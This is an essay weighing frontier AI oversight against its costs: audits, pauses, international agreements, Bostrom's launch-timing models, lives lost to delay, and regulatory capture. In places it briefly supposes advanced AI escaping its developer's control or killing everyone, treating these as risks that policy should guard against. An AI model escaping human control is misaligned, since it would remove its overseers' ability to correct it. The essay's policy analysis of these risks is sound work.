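Audits can increase the overall risk if official approval makes people less careful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. Without audits, its developer and customers are wary, and a dangerous model causes a disaster in 10% of cases, so the overall risk is 0.1%. With audits, auditors catch half of the dangerous models. But everyone trusts a model that has passed, uses it more widely and watches it less, so the dangerous models that auditors miss cause a disaster in 25% of cases. The overall risk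 rises to 0.5% × 25%, or 0.125%.

Rating agencies had a similar effect when investors relied on their grades instead of examining the mortgages. An evaluator can reduce the danger by reporting what it tested, what it could not test and how sure it is, rather than simply giving a pass, as METR did in its review of Anthropic. Inspection can continue after release. The law can also keep companies responsible for whatever auditors miss, so that they still have a reason to be careful after approval. Amodei writes that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees with him that liability is essential but not enough on its own.

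### Development moving elsewhere

Strict rules could move development to companies or countries that take less care. Suppose the most careful country has all the frontier development, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a new law cuts that to 0.8%. If a tenth of development then moves to places where the risk would be 3% if all development happened there, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 3%, or 1.02%, slightly higher than before the law. If only a twentieth moves, the total is 0.91%, and the law still reduces risk. Whether the law helps depends on how much work moves and how dangerous it is in the new location, and people who raise this objection seldom estimate either.

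If a country's rule covers every company able to build frontier models, development can't move to a less regulated company within that country. Between countries, the main worry is China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that American companies were 4 to 8 months ahead of China. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because much of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods. Slowing American development would therefore slow China's too. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by governments, so China could steal the capabilities produced by a race almost immediately. Slowing down while greatly improving security might even lengthen the American lead, and the United States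 could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

This answer works for a slowdown of several months, but not for a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei would seek cooperation with China while keeping chip export controls, and he notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline between the two countries.

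International agreements could delay advanced AI by years, but countries would keep accumulating chips that they aren't allowed to use for advancing AI, which becomes dangerous if the agreement breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement and estimates that if it broke down in 2033, AI would then improve itself 25 times as fast as it would have without the agreement, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second, leaving almost no time to react.

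The AI Futures Project recognizes this problem and has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapses. That might deter cheating, but it would be alarming to maintain for decades. Limiting the number of chips countries build would reduce the danger more directly. Inspectors would also need to find data centers that a country had kept outside the agreement, which requires monitoring equipment that isn't fully developed yet.

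Slowing AI development can be dangerous even if nobody cheats. In Gan's model, a slower pace means more months at each level of capability, and AI systems could cause harm in any of those months. Slowing down reduces total risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough during that time. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research without doing more safety research would raise the risk. A rule that slows developers down should therefore also require them to do more safety research.

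### Political abuse

A government that can block a dangerous model can also threaten to block a harmless one. It might punish a company whose executives criticized the president, or favor a company whose models repeated official views. In the worst case, officials would use their control over the most powerful AI to make themselves impossible to remove from power. If a permanent loss of self-government is as bad as the death of every American, a blocking power that raised the probability of that loss by 1 in 34,000 would cause $100 billion of expected harm.

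Amodei's safeguard is a well-defined administrative process that rules out arbitrary or secret decisions. The law could list the dangers that justify an order, require officials to publish their reasons, let the company appeal quickly to a court and make every order expire. The FRONTIER Act already has expiring orders and puts the burden of justifying them on the government. Such safeguards work only if the courts are independent and officials obey them, and a government bent on abuse may undermine the courts or ignore them. But it would also have other ways to pressure AI companies, such as contracts and export licenses, so only part of the danger comes from the new power.

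The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on compute applies to every frontier company equally, so a government can't easily use it against one it dislikes. A bribed official could still ignore violations, but this would be easier to catch, because a company has either kept to the limit or exceeded it. If officials instead block models they consider too risky, nobody can prove that a particular judgment was biased. For this and other reasons, Lifland would start with limits on compute, while Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Amodei's method lets a careful company move faster than a reckless one, which a limit on compute does not, but it depends on officials to tell the two apart.

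## The objection that oversight delays the benefits of AI

An expected-value calculation has to include the people a policy fails to save as well as those it protects. If advanced AI would cure cancer, a rule that delayed it by a year would lead to the deaths of patients whom an earlier cure would have saved. These deaths are easy to leave out because nobody can name those patients. But a calculation that multiplies a 1% chance of disaster by 8 billion deaths is incomplete if it ignores millions of likelier deaths from delay.

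### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette. A healthy person who plays roulette risks a life that was otherwise in no danger, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive will die within a few decades. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. His earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who might live in the future, but here he counts only people who already exist.

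His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

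(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, (1 − x) × 60 would have to exceed 40, and the threshold would be 33%.

In practice developers could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, and the best launch date is the one that gives people now alive the longest expected lives. These are some of the results:

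| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The longest delays tend to be justified when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very fast.

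Bostrom then adds refinements that lengthen or shorten the wait. Without them, the second model gives a wait of 9.4 years for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because distant centuries then count for little while dying soon still counts almost in full. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value an extra year less when they already expect a long life, it rises to 8.4 years. A government that followed this last version would launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

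Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers reach AGI, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. The best pause before deployment is then 1.3 years. If someone could shorten the five years before AGI, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach AGI as soon as possible and then take the same pause.

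He says the models alone cannot settle any policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programs, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by taking precautions, since that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up.

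One of his models also partly supports outside testing. In it, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and each safety test gives a rough indication. Launching sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly gives a better expected result than any date chosen in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which is a reason to give an outside body the power to block a launch.

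### The lives lost in a year of delay

A simpler sum shows how much risk a delay has to remove. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion. The delay saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than

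62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76%,

or about 0.8 percentage points.

A year's delay would have to lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That is about 260 times the reduction needed to justify oversight that cost $100 billion and caused no delay, which would have to lower the risk of losing every American by only 1 in 34,000. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, a year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the whole risk. If the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimated, the delay would have to remove about a quarter of it.

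The required reduction in risk is proportional to the share of deaths that AI would prevent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the year's delay would result in 6.2 million deaths, and it would have to lower the risk by only 0.08 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300, to make up for them. That is a fifth of the risk the superforecasters estimated, or a fortieth of the experts' estimate. The calculation is the same if AI has a 10% chance of preventing every death.

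However, the size of the benefits is connected to the size of the risk. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the circumstances where it would raise living standards most. The expert panel of 2026 likewise put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity five times as high if progress is rapid. Someone who expects AI to abolish disease should therefore not use a risk estimate that assumes a much weaker technology.

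Counting lives also treats every death as an equal loss, although many of the people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would postpone each of the 62 million deaths by ten years. A year's delay would then lose 620 million years of life, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years. The delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.2 percentage points to make up for the loss. If AI is going to kill everyone, a year's delay also gives everyone another year of life. With a 10% risk, that adds 820 million years of life in expectation, more than the 620 million lost. On these numbers, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it made AI no safer. If survivors could expect to live 1,400 years, this benefit would be trivial and the required reduction would return to about 0.8 percentage points.

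Bostrom's second model overstates the harm of short delays. It assigns everyone a 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year so that people have an average of 40 years left. The real figure is 0.76%, because most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away.

The difference in death rates matters a great deal when a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 18%, which raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a gain of one part in 40. In the model, one person in 40 also dies during that year, so the gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best wait is only 8 months. With a death rate of 0.76%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, since people become more likely to die as they age, but it would still be measured in years.

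### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, and answered some of their criticisms. Several readers objected that the paper gives too little attention to other ways of extending lives, such as medical research, which could make progress without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Bostrom agreed that such progress would make the best delay longer. He also concluded that any pause should come as late as possible, when AI can already help medicine.

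He also said that he had chosen 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. That is weaker than claiming the risk is acceptable. As he notes in the paper, x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people are equivalent in the model. Few people would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

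The exclusion of future generations drew the most criticism. One reader reran the second model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, and was not endorsing it as the whole truth. He added that governments act more as if they care about their living citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever exist. His critic answered that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

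Both observations seem correct, and together they count against the shortest delays, since even modest concern for the future is enough to make people prefer a much longer wait. But supporters of oversight cannot start counting future generations only when this objection comes up. If they count mainly people already alive, as Shulman and Thornley do, they have to count in full the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

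Someone who cared only about whether humanity survives would wait longer still. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching AI against the other extinction risks humanity faces while it waits. If those other risks came to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, humanity would be most likely to survive if it waited about 29 years. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish developers would accept larger risks, so a new safety technique might encourage them to launch earlier.

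In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. He offers no survey, and people might refuse partly because they doubted the promised medicine would work. On LessWrong, Bostrom answered a similar complaint that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. He thinks the question of who should decide about AI is separate.

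The comparison with surgery also fails because the patient is 8 billion people with different prospects. Suppose again that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Launching it would raise the life expectancy of someone with 5 years left if the risk were below 80%, but for a child with 70 years left, the risk would have to be below 22%. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and thinks that prioritizing the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. That is a good reason not to let healthy people in rich countries set the pace alone. But if the sick chose an early launch, children would also bear the risk and could not opt out.

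Another reader thought the models left out an outcome worse than death, in which a few people would use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever and longer lives would make the loss worse.

### Growth against extinction

AI could make people richer as well as healthier. Jones studied how much risk of extinction higher incomes would justify. In his basic model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction, and society chooses how many years to use it.

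One more year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. The cost of the first year is then 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people become richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop when v reaches 10.

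How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
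|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% of consumption and gains only 10%, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Uncertainty about the annual risk can therefore leave it unclear whether society should use the AI for forty years or not at all. *Modifying Jones’ “AI Dilemma” Model*, a post that adapts the model, reports that researchers have measured γ at about 1.5. With that value and a 1% annual risk, Jones's rule allows about eight years of use, which carries a total risk of 8% and raises consumption to a little over twice today's level.

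Even unlimited wealth would not justify a large risk if γ is 2 or more. When γ is 2, satisfaction in the model is 6 units today and can never exceed 7. A person offered infinite consumption should therefore accept a risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%, and less if ordinary economic growth would have made them richer anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* has a similar result. Once γ exceeds 1, a planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

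The answer changes if AI also makes people live longer. Extra consumption adds less to a person's life the richer they already are, but in Jones's model lower mortality adds years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. If AI doubled a person's remaining years from 40 to 80, launching it would raise their life expectancy at any extinction risk below 50%. The objection to delay therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits. Someone who expects AI to speed up growth but not to change death rates much has much less reason to oppose a delay that makes AI safer.

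*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) uses Jones's model to study a six-month pause before deploying AI that would raise growth to 30% a year. Houlden assumed the pause would lower the annual existential risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did more harm than good, because it postponed the growth. It helped only when the value of extra consumption fell slowly as people grew richer, and either the larger risk reduction applied or the government gave more weight to the future. But the possible gain, up to about 3.3% of the value of the future, was much larger than the typical loss of around 0.4%. The analysis leaves out any effect of AI on mortality.

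### Learning from use, and the case that speed is safer

Delay can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to learn about a danger. As Jones notes, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2023 that it may be best for society to adopt a technology like AI slowly if some of its harm is irreversible. For example, nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

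Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024 by assuming that people learn about harms mainly by using the technology. If a flaw affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only a 1% chance of revealing it, while a release to a million users will almost certainly reveal it. In that case, regulators learn little by waiting, and faster adoption exposes the problem sooner. Gans's argument is stronger when regulators can reverse adoption.

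The two conclusions are compatible because they apply to different harms. For bad advice, fraud or lost jobs, wide use is often the best test, and governments can respond to the problems it reveals. But if a system might escape its developer's control, full deployment could reveal the problem too late to fix it.

Other economists think that speed could make humanity safer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, explains an argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2020. As people become richer, they care less about further consumption and will spend more on safety. Faster growth may raise the annual risk but shorten the dangerous period. For example, a 1% annual risk over 20 years adds up to 18%, while a 1.5% annual risk over 10 years adds up to 14%. Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with Philip Trammell. They stress that faster progress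 also reduces the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology.

Speeding up progress reduces dangers that persist until something better replaces the technology that causes them. It doesn't help when each new step brings its own danger, because there are just as many steps and less time to prepare for each. An untested superintelligence is mostly a danger of the second kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also relies on governments spending some of the new wealth on safety. If they don't, the risk may not fall as the economy grows. The argument therefore supports combining growth with strong safety policy, but only weakly supports leaving developers alone.

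Clancy did a similar calculation for biology, where faster science brings both better medicine and more dangerous engineered viruses. He found that the benefits outweighed the harm as long as the new dangers raised annual mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points and could not end civilization. Once he included the possibility that civilization would end, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used, because the experts' estimate of the annual extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model using the experts' figures, faster science was a mistake for anyone who valued humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters. For AI too, disagreement about extinction risk probably matters more than disagreement about the value of new medicine.

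### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators have faced the same choice for decades. After an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. Elsewhere, women who took it during pregnancy gave birth to roughly 10,000 children with severe defects.

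Slow approval also causes deaths. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, which sped up its reviews. Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting new drugs sooner. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, even on extreme assumptions, so by these estimates faster review saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as were lost.

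Regulators have a reason to be too slow. Congress holds hearings when they approve a drug that harms identifiable people, but hardly anyone knows who died waiting for a good drug they delayed. The right level of caution also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the usual standard of proof is much too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs, because most patients will soon die without a new treatment. An AI regulator would face similar pressures, and a law could counter them by setting deadlines for reviews and requiring estimates of the harm each delay causes.

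The worst outcome from AI could be far worse than the worst outcome from a drug. A bad drug harms people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it. If the faster reviews had also brought a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth, the expected loss would have been 8,200 lives, or about 328,000 years of life, which would have outweighed their whole benefit. Experience with drugs is therefore useful for regulating AI for medical advice or diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to how carefully to test a system that might escape human control.

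The 1992 reform suggests a way to reduce the delays caused by AI oversight. Congress kept the requirement to prove that drugs were safe and effective, and funded more staff to review the evidence. An AI regulator with enough skilled staff and computing power could likewise shorten its reviews without lowering its standards.

### How much delay oversight would cause

Rules on frontier development affect different benefits from rules on the use of existing models. If regulators hold back a new frontier model, hospitals and laboratories can still use the models they already have, so the loss is whatever the new model would have added. A rule that stops doctors from using an existing diagnostic tool causes deaths immediately and does almost nothing to prevent extinction. If the tool would save 100,000 people a year, a year's ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 82,000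 to save as many lives in expectation, and it probably wouldn't lower it at all. People who fear a catastrophe could therefore support both slower frontier development and faster adoption of existing AI.

The next table repeats the calculation for delays of different lengths. For each one, it shows the smallest reduction in the risk of losing all 8.2 billion people that would offset the lives lost to the delay.

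| Delay to the benefits of advanced AI | If AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 30 days | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Five months | 1 in 320 | 1 in 3,200 |
| One year | 1 in 130 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Ten years | 1 in 13 | 1 in 130 |

Disclosure need not delay a model's release, because a company can write a safety report while it trains and tests the model. It therefore belongs at the top of the table or above it. Writing the report takes some staff time, as other paperwork does.

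Audits could take longer. If every model came out 30 days late, the longest that the government's voluntary reviews now take, the benefits would also arrive 30 days late. The delays would not add up across models if the company could work on the next model during the review. Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait by doing most of their checks during development.

Limits on a company's internal use of new models delay the benefits more, because they slow the research that produces later models. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by up to five months. If the medical benefits also arrived five months later, the waiting period would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points to make up for the delay, or by 0.03 points if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. A reduction of 0.3 points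 is most of the total risk estimated by the superforecasters, but only a tenth of that estimated by the experts.

Delaying one project can postpone the benefits of AI by much less time than it postpones the project. Lifland put the overall delay from Anthropic's six-week postponement at only 2 to 3 days. Critics who think such a short delay will hardly improve safety should accept that it will also hardly postpone any cures. Even if AI were going to prevent every death, a 3-day delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by 1 in 16,000. If regulators block one company's model while its rivals are a few months behind, the public waits at most those few months for a similar model.

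Some precautions need not delay the technology. In Gan's model, for example, the extra computing power for safety research came from capacity that would have served customers, and no capability arrived late. Customers would lose some services, which is also a delayed benefit, but that loss is smaller than a year without new medicine.

A ten-year moratorium is much harder to justify. If AI would prevent all deaths, the delay would lead to over 600 million deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects a decade of research to halve it could accept the moratorium, but someone who puts it at 3% could not, unless they also gave weight to future generations or doubted that AI would do so much for medicine.

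Governments could make up some of the lost time by speeding up the steps that follow a discovery. Bostrom notes that new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take time to reach patients around the world. If regulators used AI to run trials faster, or rich countries paid to distribute new drugs sooner, patients could get a treatment on the original date even if the AI that discovered it arrived a year late.

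## The objection that oversight entrenches the largest firms

Oversight can also make it harder for new companies to compete with the ones that lead AI today. Critics usually call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Established firms can bring this about by lobbying for rules that suit them, but entrenchment can also happen without capture. Compliance can cost small firms more in proportion to their size, even if nobody intends that, and rivals who meet to discuss safety can end up agreeing not to compete.

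### What compliance costs

A safety team of 50 people at $400,000 each costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 4% for one with $500 million. If each company's profit would otherwise be a fifth of its revenue, the team reduces profit by 0.5% at the larger company and 20% at the smaller one.

Published estimates for lighter duties are much lower. When the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that frontier developers report on their models and safety tests, it expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours each. At $200 an hour, that is $67,000 per company. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI products would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. So $20 million is far too high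 for disclosure. Neither estimate covers the constant outside verification that the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, and $20 million could be about right for that.

The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that Erick Erickson says the AI model Claude mostly wrote, argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a startup cannot. It recommends product liability instead, whose cost grows with the harm a product does. That is an advantage, but liability does little to deter harms too large for a company to pay for.

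Waiting for approval can cost a newcomer more than the paperwork does. If a startup spends $100 million a month and has no revenue, it loses $100 million when a regulator holds its first model for a month, which is five times the annual cost of the safety team. An established company can keep selling its existing models while it waits. Deadlines for reviews therefore protect competition, and they also protect patients waiting for a cure.

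### Evidence from other industries

The best-known evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration, measured as the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook gaining market share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

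The GDPR applied to small suppliers as well as large ones, whereas the frontier AI laws exempt most small companies. But customers could easily favor large suppliers again, as websites did under the GDPR. A website could get into trouble over a supplier's mistakes, so it had reason to prefer a well-known name. A hospital choosing between an audited model and an exempt startup's model might reason the same way, and the startup would lose the sale despite its exemption.

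Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found a larger effect among phone apps. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. This result is a poor guide to frontier AI because many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small legal cost can make them not worth keeping. Any developer that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford legal advice.

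Regulation can also let newcomers in. Before 1984, American makers of generic drugs often had to repeat the original manufacturer's clinical trials. Congress then allowed them to show only that their copy delivered the same drug to the body in the same way. Generics' share of prescriptions has since risen from 19% to about 90%. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that accuses Dario Amodei of using safety to crush competitors, compares regulatory capture to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic could pass it. The comparison is apt, but Congress made approval easier for generics and kept its safety rules.

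An AI regulator could similarly give a quick review to a model with no dangerous capabilities beyond those of models already tested. The shortcut would be less reliable than it is for drugs, because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, while two models with the same test scores may behave differently.

### Which companies the thresholds cover

Lawmakers have tried to answer the objection by exempting smaller companies.

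| Law or bill | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | The same, plus over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports |
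| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | The same, plus over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | The same, plus over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed verifier |

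Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the act covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He is largely right. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 70 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, which at $2 an hour costs around $140 million, more than any ordinary startup spends. The highest tier covers roughly five companies, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026). For a company that only just reaches that tier, $20 million a year is 1.2% of revenue and 0.6% of AI spending.

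The burden could be heavier in the middle tier. A company at the tier's lower limit earns about $17 million a year and spends $333 million on AI, so a $20 million bill would exceed its revenue but be only 6% of its spending. Spending is the better guide to whether the company could pay, because investors are funding it. The company would also need only a yearly audit, which should cost much less than $20 million.

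Erickson warns in a column that if approval depended on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. That would be true of a license required to operate, but under these laws, companies below a threshold have fewer duties.

Exemptions based on revenue can miss dangerous developers, since a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that an earlier draft would have let a rich laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations, citing the startup Safe Superintelligence, last valued at $32 billion. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this, although the post treats the problem as solved. Such a laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but without $50 million in revenue it would escape the audit however much it spent. Applying the audit to any company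 with $1 billion in AI spending would close the gap and still spare every small firm.

Thresholds can also discourage growth. Suppose a company has just under $500 million in revenue, makes a 20% profit on each sale, and would owe $20 million a year once it reached $500 million. It would need another $100 million of revenue to break even, so it might choose not to grow. Similarly, many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop at 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated that these laws act like a 2.3% tax on labor. They also found that small firms benefited most, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

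AI companies that double their revenue in a year are unlikely to stop growing to avoid an audit, but they may struggle with the timing. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a company that enters the middle tier after the act's first year would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A longer period, with duties phased in, would help newcomers and reduce safety only slightly. The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small firms as computing gets cheaper, but dangerous models could fall below the thresholds if developers learned to build them with less computing power.

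### Open-weight models

The main developers of open-weight models are too large to benefit much from exemptions. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose, and estimates that its open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. An order to suspend an open model would achieve little once people had downloaded it. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights may require a new risk assessment. This puts an extra burden on open developers, but for a good reason, since a mistake is harder to undo once the weights are public.

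Much of the harm from losing open models would fall on smaller companies, since many of them adapt an open model instead of paying a competitor for access to a closed one. The FRONTIER Act could also affect them directly. It adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in later modifications, and it is not entirely clear whether a startup that adapts someone else's model would inherit the original total. One sentence in the bill could rule this out.

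Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and cited the $500 million exemption in SB 53. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and pacing that would not constrain companies that are catching up, including open-weight developers. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power anyway because the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, and open models only shift some of that power to other chip owners.

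The laws broadly support his argument about small companies, but his argument about pacing is weaker. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier would let a newcomer catch up with leaders such as Anthropic, but it would then apply to the newcomer too and make overtaking them hard. Newcomers have usually displaced established technology companies by overtaking them. Companies could still compete on price, reliability and safety, but the limit would favor those that already have customers.

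### Rules that suit the companies they bind

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation and that it mainly serves their interests, above all by keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for 40 years decided which routes American airlines could fly and never approved a new major carrier. Suppose a rule lets five AI companies collect, between them, an extra $10 a year from each of 200 million customers. Each company gains an average of $400 million a year, enough to justify a large lobbying budget, while a customer who would save only $10 has little reason to read the legislation.

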